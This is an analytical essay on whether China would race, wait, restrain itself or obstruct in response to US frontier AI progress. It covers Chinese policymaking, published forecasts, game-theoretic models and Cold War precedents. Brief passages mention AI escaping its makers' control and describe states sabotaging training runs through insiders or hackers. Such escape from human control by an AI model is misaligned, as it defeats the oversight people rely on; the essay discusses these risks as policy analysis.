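# Would China race, wait or slow down? How the Chinese government responds to US progress in frontier AI

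## The question, the possible responses and who decides in Beijing

Nearly all the companies at or near the frontier of AI are American or Chinese, and the American ones lead. Much of American AI policy rests on a guess about how the Chinese government will respond to that lead. Some people expect Beijing to match every American advance, or to press on if the United States slows down. Others think Beijing wants something different from AI and will mostly pursue that whatever the United States does.

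In April 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, held an online panel called *The Stakes of Sino-American AI Competition* (2025). Harry Krejsa of the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology, who was in the audience, asked why AI had not already done more to destabilise relations between the two countries. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard what American laboratories expected AI to do to the economy, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". This raises the question of why Beijing had not reacted more strongly, which the panel left largely unanswered, according to Rinehart (2025) in *China's AI Strategy*. Rinehart's own answer is that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy soon than about distant breakthroughs.

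Other explanations are possible. Xi may not believe the laboratories' claims. He may believe them but lack the chips to do much in response. He may be reacting in secret, or openly but in a way that people looking for a Chinese Manhattan Project do not count as a reaction.

### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Compute is the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. A US congressional commission on China, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered*, extended the definition to "all cognitive domains" and urged Congress to fund a Manhattan Project-like programme to build AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field, although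 the Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors.

The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous because it can also mean "general-purpose AI". Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top-priority project of the Communist Party's technology planners, and CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* also counts the national government among those pursuing it. An essay in the High Capacity newsletter, reproduced on the site Personal Learnings, is more sceptical. The Beijing city government's 2023 measures on *tongyong* AI covered computing infrastructure, data, models and applications, much as any AI plan would.

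Officials' spending is better evidence than the phrase alone. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic cites a funding round in which the industry ministry named AGI as a focus. The projects aimed at data centres with 1,024 GPUs (the processors that train AI models), a tiny number by American standards. The ministry also put AGI on the same list as the metaverse.

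### When the United States pulls ahead, and when it holds back

How Beijing responds when the United States pulls ahead and how it responds when the United States slows down are separate questions, but American debate tends to conflate them. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The claim that China won't is a prediction about what it would do if America slowed down. The most readily available evidence, that China has worked hard to catch up, comes from years when American companies were going as fast as they could.

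ChatGPT is a good example of the United States pulling ahead. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and Chinese leaders found that their companies had fallen behind. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for such systems that demanded truth and accuracy in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars objected, companies lobbied, and the final rules of July 2023 were softer. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, sees a cycle here: Chinese leaders loosen their grip on AI when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. If that is right, the loosening of 2023 is a poor guide to an American pause. A pause would let China close the gap, and a closing gap might bring more control from Beijing and not a sprint. (It might not. Carnegie also thinks that a weak economy now pulls the other way.)

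Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that democracies can pace, meaning deliberately limit the speed of frontier development, only up to the size of their lead. Beyond that, Chinese projects that do not pace would pull ahead. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's best models trail by about six and a half months. If American laboratories paused for a year, Chinese firms could carry on as before, with no new order from Beijing, and Americans would see China "pressing on". They would learn very little from this about whether Beijing would answer an American sprint with a crash programme.

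The firms might not carry on at the same speed either, because their work would be harder with nobody ahead to follow. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow American work on security and on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend).

### Five possible responses

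Most predictions about Beijing describe one of five responses, or a mixture of them. The table lists each response with the evidence that would indicate it.

| Response | What it means | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Beijing answers the American programme with a comparable one | A central budget for frontier training on the American scale; orders that pool the best chips in one or two laboratories; sudden secrecy around people and sites |
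| Selective response | Beijing invests heavily, but in chosen fields or uses and not in a copy of the American programme | Money and targets for factories, robots or domestic chips; compute spread across many users |
| Waiting | Beijing leaves the lead to the United States and adopts the technology once it is proven or cheaper | Little state money for frontier training; laboratories that reproduce American results at lower cost |
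| Restraint | Beijing deliberately limits its own development, alone or by agreement | Licences that firms need before they train or release very capable models; cancelled projects; treaty offers that would bind China too |
| Obstruction | Beijing slows the United States down | Documented theft or sabotage; export bans on materials; a closed Chinese market |

These signs are less clear in practice, though budgets are the easiest to read. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) reports that the four largest American data-centre companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and no known Chinese state programme comes near that figure. Some smaller cases look like matching, but one programme in one field is closer to selective response. For example, The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) describes a project that connects AI agents to China's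 national supercomputing network, and presents it as a rival to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for AI in science.

When the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to favour Chinese chipmakers, Brookings reports. A government determined to match American models this year would presumably have taken the chips. But the limits could also be seen as obstruction, since they cost an American company sales, or as part of a longer race for self-reliance. Beijing's use of the chips it already has is more revealing. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), finds that the plan aims to get more output from existing hardware through national planning, local oversight and cloud services for businesses. This approach is very different from giving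 the best chips to one laboratory.

Secret development is hard to assess because a well-hidden programme leaves no evidence. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, examined a large military complex near the capital and found no public sign of large-scale AI computing there, though he notes that a covert programme would hide it. Such a programme would still need chips, and 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

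China's licensing rules and diplomatic offers are weak evidence of restraint. Chinese companies must file public generative AI services with the internet regulator, and Carnegie Endowment counts 238 filings in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. These checks focus on what a chatbot tells its users, especially about politics, and don't limit how capable the model may be. The Wire China (2025) lists a proposal by a government-supported safety association to cooperate against "substantial AI risks" and a governance plan that Premier Li Qiang announced in 2025. Both are invitations to cooperate. An offer to cap China's own training runs, with some means of verification, would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

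Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is also hard to classify. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on a large scale, according to Brookings. Copying mainly speeds up the copier and does little to slow the American firm, except by helping a cheaper competitor. It fits waiting at least as well as obstruction, even though it looks like theft.

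None of these lists includes passivity. A passive government makes no response, perhaps because it has not noticed US progress or does not care, whereas a restrained one has chosen a limit and gives something up to keep to it. From outside, passivity, restraint and inability look the same, since none of them produces a crash programme. A laboratory without enough chips to train a huge model has not shown restraint by failing to train one. Good evidence of restraint would be a Chinese company or agency that could have gone further and wanted to, but was stopped by a rule.

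### Who acts for China

So far "Beijing" has meant a single actor, which is a simplification. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, dispute the common picture of a top-down system in which nobody below the leadership has much say.

Xi and the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people who lead the Communist Party, set direction. They held a study session on AI in April 2025, and state television stressed self-reliance and an "application-oriented" approach in its headline. In 2023 the leadership created a Central Science and Technology Commission under the Party. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, describes this as almost a return to the centralised system of the Cold War.

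The State Council, China's cabinet, turns direction into policy through ministries that compete with one another. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* calls the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, arguably the most powerful of them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with manufacturers, and the Ministry of Science and Technology deals with research. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is also the office of a Party commission. Its first concern is what people read and hear.

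Influence over AI has shifted between these bodies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the science ministry led after 2017, the CAC dominated from 2020, and the NDRC rose once the economy faltered. Outsiders can partly track these shifts through the order in which agencies sign a regulation, which reflects their rank. The CAC signed the July 2023 generative AI rules first and the NDRC second, ahead of five other agencies.

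The army and the security services are harder to see. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has its own equipment department and science and technology committee. Security controls are visible mostly through their effects. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly surrendered their passports because they may know state secrets, and the authorities have told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. At the US-China talks on AI in 2024, the foreign ministry led a Chinese delegation that also included the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC, the industry ministry and the Party's foreign affairs commission, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. Sheehan lists no military or intelligence body, although a promise to limit AI would mean little unless it bound those bodies too.

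The companies that build most of the models have their own owners and aims. DeepSeek is the best known. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control through a funding round in mid-2026 and repeatedly told investors that he was pursuing AGI (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Moonshot, a rival start-up, also names AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive talks about it. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist, describes the country as a whole as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", by which he means that it takes AI very seriously as a tool for the whole economy. Liang may therefore be racing to AGI while the planners at the NDRC are not.

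State investment makes these firms less independent of the government, but it does not make them government agencies. DeepSeek's next round raised about $15 billion, with the private companies Tencent and CATL among the largest investors, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. State-owned investors supplied 27 per cent, based on figures in BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, and the national AI fund put in about $150 million, or one per cent. Officials also have other ways to influence the company. In 2025, authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were reportedly screening investors before they could meet its managers.

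### How a slogan becomes money or rules

The process usually starts with a phrase from Xi. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI development should draw on the "new whole-nation system", the Chinese term for concentrating state, scientific and industrial resources on one goal. Less than six weeks later, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*, the industry ministry met to turn his instructions into a work plan for putting AI into industry.

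Xi's ideas can take years to become formal policy. He began to speak of "new quality productive forces", roughly growth through advanced technology, in July 2023, but the Party and the State Council issued a full set of Opinions, with 19 tasks, only on 9 October 2026 (National Law Review, *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces*, 2026). Opinions of this kind give policy direction and generally lack the binding force of a law or regulation. For enforceable rules, an agency such as the CAC has to draft measures for a particular technology, and companies and scholars then have a chance to push back, as they did in 2023.

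Money moves more quickly, because local officials do not wait for a law. Carnegie Endowment likens AI Plus, the national initiative to spread AI through the economy, in its early form to a "policy meme", a rallying cry that did not assign responsibilities. Liaoning, a north-eastern province with much heavy industry, responded with a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. Provinces compete for investment and their leaders want to look capable, so many pursue the same goal at once. The Opinions of October 2026 promise more computing power and breakthroughs in core AI technology, but they also tell officials to avoid "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors and threaten to hold them responsible for major losses from blind investment, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). If provincial AI projects multiply after an American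 breakthrough, the leadership in Beijing may therefore not have ordered them and may prefer to restrain them.

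## The competing predictions and the reasoning behind them

People who predict different Chinese responses often agree about what China has done so far. They disagree about what its leaders will come to believe about advanced AI, and above all about how much a country loses by coming second.

### Matching: Beijing wakes up late

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this prediction in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays with a chapter on China called *The Free World Must Prevail*. His first premise is that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years. He compares this with the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive,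 and might even allow the leading country to destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

The second premise is that Party leaders will notice. Writing in 2024, Aschenbrenner expected them to "take note" once AI began to automate software engineering and American companies started to build trillion-dollar computing clusters. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT came out and was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

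He also argued that China could compete once it tried. It could already make chips on a 7-nanometre process, which he considered good enough, and he estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B was only two to three times worse per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. In a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, which would matter a great deal if the largest clusters need 100 gigawatts. Chinese spies could take the algorithms from American laboratories, whose security he thought very poor.

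Aschenbrenner is equally pessimistic about a mutual slowdown. If a few months' lead is decisive, a country that cheats on a treaty could win outright before anyone stops it. He expects China to try to match US progress while it thinks it still has a chance of winning. Once it is clear that the United States will win, however, he expects China to accept limits in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

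*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, turns a similar forecast into a month-by-month story, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and trails the United States by six months. The General Secretary distrusts software companies and prefers manufacturing, but hawks in the Party persuade him to start nationalising AI research. He sets up a closed zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends more than 80 per cent of new chips there. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal the leading American model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because the zone has no outside connections.

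By August 2027 the fictional China is two months behind and falling further back, because AI speeds up its research tenfold and American research 25-fold. Some officials want to move against Taiwan, while others want to try another theft. Beijing also sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty but makes no progress. Within about a year, the scenario's Chinese leadership tries to match the US, obstruct it and persuade it to show restraint, depending on how far behind China is.

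Critics usually dispute the premise of a decisive advantage. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb and argues that Chinese laboratories would probably follow an American breakthrough closely. Aschenbrenner answers that a lead of months might be enough. That depends on how fast AI would improve once it did its own research, which comparisons with earlier technologies cannot settle.

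The premise that Beijing will wake up seems weaker. Neither text explains in much detail why Xi would draw the same conclusions from the evidence as people in San Francisco. Quiet years also cannot disprove a prediction that Beijing will wake up eventually. *AI 2027* at least gave a date, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reported in May 2026 that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralise compute. (Kokotajlo and colleagues called 2027 only their single most likely year for AGI and had somewhat later median forecasts, so a missed date would not refute the mechanism.) Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Party's intentions and falls back on prudence, saying that Americans need to assume an all-out Chinese effort. That is a fair reason to prepare for such an effort, but little evidence that it is coming.

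### Obstruction: Beijing sabotages what it cannot match

A government that fears an American superintelligence could try to stop the US from building one instead of building its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers how a US Manhattan Project for superintelligence would look from China. If the project succeeds, Washington can dictate terms. If the Americans lose control of the superintelligence, China suffers along with everyone else. Beijing therefore has a reason to stop the project without knowing which outcome is more likely.

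Hendrycks and his co-authors think Beijing could stop a US frontier AI project fairly easily. Spies could find out what to target, and insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil a training run. Such runs are unpredictable enough that the victim might blame a bug. If this failed, Beijing could openly attack cooling systems or power plants, and as a last resort it could fire missiles at data centres. Burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out a disloyal employee. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

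They are pessimistic about an American pause because armed forces want exactly the capabilities it would rule out, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They therefore expect Beijing to show restraint only under threat.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence through sabotage could slow the most advanced projects for a while but probably could not halt them for good. If laboratories became very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making the standoff more stable with data centres far from cities, a clear ladder of escalation, and inspections that would let a rival tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service.

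These measures would help two governments that already saw AI this way. But the prediction requires Chinese leaders to regard a particular American data centre as a threat to their survival. If they think of AI as something like electricity, they have little reason to risk a war over a data centre. Spying, by contrast, is cheap and useful on any view of AI, so a stolen model would be weak evidence for the theory.

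### A different contest

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in The Wire China that American companies are racing one another to AGI and that China is not in the race. They say that most of Beijing's influential advisers see today's models as a promising step towards AGI but probably not a sufficient one, and that the leadership has never made AGI a national target. In their view, the leadership wants to move away from low-cost, export-led growth, and needs a very large number of ordinary firms to use AI to do so. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, an American breakthrough would mainly give China something new to adopt.

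Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, had already warned that talk of an AI race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety. A co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's goes further in Transformer, suggesting that American talk of a race may produce the Chinese effort it describes. There is only a little evidence for this. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

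The same article reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A sales pitch can still be true, and the motives of American executives are not evidence of what Xi wants.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a reason to think that China could do well without racing. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues against the "leading sector" theory, which holds that countries rise by being the first to dominate a few new industries. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarises his view that the big gains come from general-purpose technologies and go to the countries that spread them most widely. Ding told China Leadership Monitor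 that electricity is special because nearly every sector of the economy can use it. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) lists the cases behind his argument, which come from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan.

Ding's theory explains which countries gain from a technology. It predicts what Beijing will do only if Beijing believes something similar, though people often confuse the two claims. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding called China "very much a fast follower" in AI, and according to Lawfare he finds that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts imply. A government with that weakness might work harder at adoption or look for a shortcut at the frontier.

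One objection that seems serious is that "China is not racing" describes the present, so Aschenbrenner could accept it. He thinks Beijing has not yet recognized what is at stake in frontier AI, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think it has and wants something else. A few more years of Chinese spending on factory robots would fit both views.

The second is that AI, unlike electricity, might help to improve itself. If AI can do research, the decades in which late adopters used to catch up might shrink to months. A government may also fear dependence on a rival more than slow growth. Xi could fund a frontier programme that made no economic sense to keep Chinese industry from running on American models. A forecaster would have to add such political motives to Ding's theory. Daniel Drezner's essay in a roundtable on Ding's book is titled "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions" (Drezner,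 Wei and colleagues, 2025).

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, in effect offers a reply. She told Transformer that adoption suits China's strong industrial base, plentiful sector-specific data and large pool of mid-level talent, while betting everything on scale would make no sense with so few advanced chips. Her point about scale would no longer apply if China got enough chips, but adoption would still suit its industrial base.

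### Restraint: a party that fears losing control

The case for Chinese restraint assumes only that the Party puts its own hold on power first. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, written soon after the draft chatbot rules of April 2023, argued that AI could help small groups organise dissent, overwhelm the censors or hack vital infrastructure, and that a government so averse to turbulence would want to go slowly. The argument could also apply to more capable systems, since an AI that nobody can reliably command would be a rival centre of power, which the Party has rarely tolerated.

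Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from Chinese leaders' obsession with control. In *Situational Awareness*, he describes robot soldiers and police who obey one leader perfectly, so that the leader need never again fear a coup or a popular revolt. Nonzero partly agrees, since the insecurity that leads Xi to restrict AI in public probably also leads him to push it in government laboratories. The two arguments differ on whether Chinese leaders expect the systems to obey. If they trust their engineers to ensure obedience, fear of disorder is a reason to develop AI faster.

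Another objection is that Beijing has not had to give anything up by being cautious. DMMF, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why everyone assumed that China would build AGI if Western laboratories stopped. One person who had spent almost a decade in China replied that the country's professed restraint was "sour grapes", because it was nowhere near the frontier and would talk about leading the world into an AGI-filled future if it got closer. This objection is hard to answer while China is behind. The best reply is probably that the Party has already accepted some disadvantages for the sake of control, as with its chatbot rules, although those concern speech more than capability.

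If Chinese leaders fear uncontrollable AI and expect the Americans to build it, stopping their own laboratories would not protect them from an American accident. Their fear would be a reason to seek a treaty or sabotage the American project, but only a weak reason to hold back alone.

### The security dilemma in numbers

Robert Jervis's "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) is the classic account of this kind of problem. What one state does to make itself safer often makes others less safe, so two governments that would both prefer calm can end up arming against each other. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, since the same chips can run a shopping assistant or design a weapon.

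A small example shows how much depends on Chinese beliefs. Suppose each country either races for the frontier or holds back. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome to China, with China's move listed first.

| Outcome (China, US) | Winning is the prize | The danger is shared | Following is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (race, hold) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| (hold, hold) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| (race, race) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
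| (hold, race) | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If China most wants to win, it should race whatever the United States does. If the Americans hold, China gets a payoff of 4 from racing and 3 from holding. If they race, it gets 2 from racing and 1 from holding. People who say that China will never slow down have this reasoning in mind. A Microsoft executive quoted by Nonzero did not believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing commonly make this claim, and that they tend to take the assumptions behind the race for granted rather than examine them one by one.

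The second column swaps two numbers, so that China now prefers mutual restraint to winning alone, perhaps because its leaders think a rushed superintelligence might escape its makers' control. Racing is still better if the United States races. Let q be the chance, as Beijing sees it, that the United States will hold. Holding is then worth 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Holding is better when 1 + 3q > 2 + q, or when q is above one half. The threshold rises if Beijing is more afraid of being left behind. If (hold, race) were worth 0 instead of 1, for example, Beijing would hold only if it put the chance of American restraint above two thirds.

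Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, believe that both countries are in something like this position. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might well run, but two runners who are both on the starting line should agree to cancel the race. They argue that a truce therefore makes more sense for both sides the closer China gets to the US.

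The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that AI may have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the one before, for instance because better AI speeds up the next round of research. They reply that two level competitors are on the flattest part of this curve, where extra effort gains little. This is not wholly convincing, because a competitor has to take the early steps to reach the more valuable later ones. Aschenbrenner expects a deal after the United States has pulled decisively ahead and China has no hope of winning, whereas they expect one when the two countries are level. In *AI 2027* the trailing side wants a treaty and the leader sees no need for one, which suggests a problem for both predictions.

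In the third column, China can copy an American breakthrough soon afterwards at a fraction of the cost, so (hold, race) rises to 3. Holding is now better for China whatever the Americans do, scoring 4 rather than 3 if they hold and 3 rather than 2 if they race. The Lowy commentary leans towards this view, as does an essay in Lawfare, which argues that AI competition has no finish line and that AI knowledge leaks quickly to competitors.

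Nothing about chips or models differs between the first two columns, and even the third depends on how cheap Chinese leaders expect copying to be. The dispute is about what they believe. (The table also leaves out sabotage. In the first two columns China does worst when it holds and the United States races, so that is where Hendrycks and his co-authors would expect Beijing to look for a third move.)

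However, China will not always show restraint when it loses little by following. In the first column, China would most like to win alone. If only (hold, race) is raised to 3, China follows while the United States races, because 3 beats 2, but races as soon as the United States holds, because 4 beats 3. This case is troubling for anyone who favours an American pause, because years of relaxed Chinese following would look reassuring but would not show how Beijing would use a pause.

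China's behaviour while the Americans race can therefore settle only part of the argument. A Chinese crash programme would count against the third column, in which China follows at low cost, but it would fit both of the first two. Separating those two requires seeing how Beijing responds to a credible American offer to stop. If China's leaders mainly want to win, they should refuse a cap that both sides can verify, or sign one and cheat. If they think the danger is shared, they should press for inspections and accept them on Chinese sites, and their spending should rise and fall with their estimate of American intentions. Under the third column, the money should go into adoption and quick copying whatever Washington does. A shortage of chips would make all of this evidence harder to interpret. Records of leaders' private conversations would be better evidence, but historians usually wait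 decades for those.

### Racing to the precipice

The table treats racing as a yes-or-no choice, but in the model in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the competitors are already racing and decide how careful to be. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone is one minus the winner's safety level. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI turns out safe. At 0 the team does not mind, and at 1 losing is as bad for it as the disaster.

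Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and both know the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, because above that level the other team could win by dropping safety altogether. The risk of disaster is then 80 per cent. In general, the highest safety level the leader can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4.

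This is close to Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. In the model, that limit holds exactly only if each side considers the other's victory as bad as a catastrophe. If both governments merely disliked losing, they could be more careful.

Surprisingly, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowledge of capabilities tends to increase the danger. Their result can be seen with two teams, enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, each settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is one half. If both capabilities are public, the average gap between the teams is one third, the leader's safety also averages one third, and the risk rises to two thirds. Teams are more careful without this information because they can't calculate exactly how much safety they must give up to win.

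The model's other assumptions about information are less realistic. It assumes that all the teams know, and agree on, how dangerous a carelessly built AI would be. If Chinese leaders thought the danger was exaggerated, they would sacrifice safety much more readily, and an American team that knew this would have to respond. In the model, the teams also choose only once and cannot negotiate, so it is a poor guide to what a treaty could achieve.

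The result also doesn't show that inspections are a bad idea. It is about knowing how capable a rival is, while the threshold of one half in the second column is about what a rival intends. Proof that American laboratories had stopped would raise q and make it easier for China to hold. But inspectors who could prove this would probably also learn how far ahead the Americans were, and neither calculation shows which effect would be larger.

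## Cold War rivals: imagined races, a secret breach and a matched cut

The archives on some older technology contests are at least partly open, so historians can compare what one government feared with what the other was doing. Americans twice raced against a programme far smaller than the one they imagined, first in the Second World War and then in the late 1950s. The United States also gave up weapons unilaterally in 1969 and 1991, and Soviet leaders responded to the two decisions in opposite ways.

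### Germany's atomic bomb

Fear of Germany gave the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, its early urgency. German scientists had split uranium in 1938, and many people thought Germany might be two years ahead, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that German scientists had learned what his own had and drawn the same conclusion.

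He was right about what they had learned. The historian Walker finds in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that German researchers had established by the end of 1941 that a reactor was feasible, almost exactly in parallel with the Americans and the British. A 150-page report urged the Army Ordnance Office, which was in charge, to move the work to an industrial scale. The office refused because Germany's military situation had become urgent, other projects needed the resources and some reactor materials were scarce.

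Many accounts date this decision to 1942. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's most famous physicist, traced it to a meeting that June with Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Walker dates it more than half a year earlier and says the Army never reconsidered it. Germany had therefore given up on an industrial programme months before Compton wrote his warning, although laboratory research continued until the end of the war.

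Heisenberg also implied that he and his colleagues had kept the bomb from Hitler for moral reasons, which would make this a case of restraint. Walker finds no documents that support this. Until 1942 the Germans expected the war to end soon and had little interest in a weapon they could not use before then. After that, they knew they could not finish a bomb in time.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that German atomic research was not leading to a bomb. Its agents could follow Heisenberg's movements with suspicious ease, and they saw no sign of the factories needed to build one. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that this evidence was indirect and negative, and that he could not treat it as final while other explanations remained possible.

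Better evidence came from the Alsos Mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In November 1944 they reached Strasbourg, where several leading German scientists worked. The scientists would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found a large collection of their papers, according to HistoryNet. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Race for the Bomb*. Groves seems to have remained somewhat unsure until the Allies seized the remaining German scientists and equipment in the spring of 1945.

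The Manhattan Project continued, partly because of that doubt but mainly because its purpose had changed. American leaders had started building the bomb to deter a German one, but now meant to use it against Japan, which had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left once it was clear that Germany was not a competitor, but none of his colleagues followed him.

The Germans misjudged the Americans just as badly. In August 1945 the British were holding a group of German physicists at Farm Hall, a house in England, and recording their conversations. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) describes their reaction to the news of Hiroshima. Most did not believe it, and Heisenberg suggested that some American "dilettante" had bluffed his own government. The Americans had found the bomb practical and assumed that Germany was building one. The Germans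 assumed that nobody was, because they had found it impractical. American forecasts that Beijing will race to build AGI often start, as Compton did, from what people in American laboratories believe the technology can do.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A few weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By December US intelligence agencies thought the Soviet missile programme might be on a "crash" basis, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this fear. In February 1959 he claimed that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted the claim as fact.

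There were already reasons for doubt. A panel of outside experts had predicted 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July 1959 but found in August that there had been only 15. It concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace. In February 1960 the agencies agreed that this was not a crash programme, but they still expected it to produce a large force quickly. The table compares their forecast with Parkinson and Potter's figure for the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

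| Date | Actual launchers | Joint US forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The analysts had seen the Soviets repeatedly test their first ICBM, the SS-6, and inferred that they would deploy it widely. But Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model, because the SS-6 was huge and its fuel had to be so cold that crews could not keep it in the missile for long.

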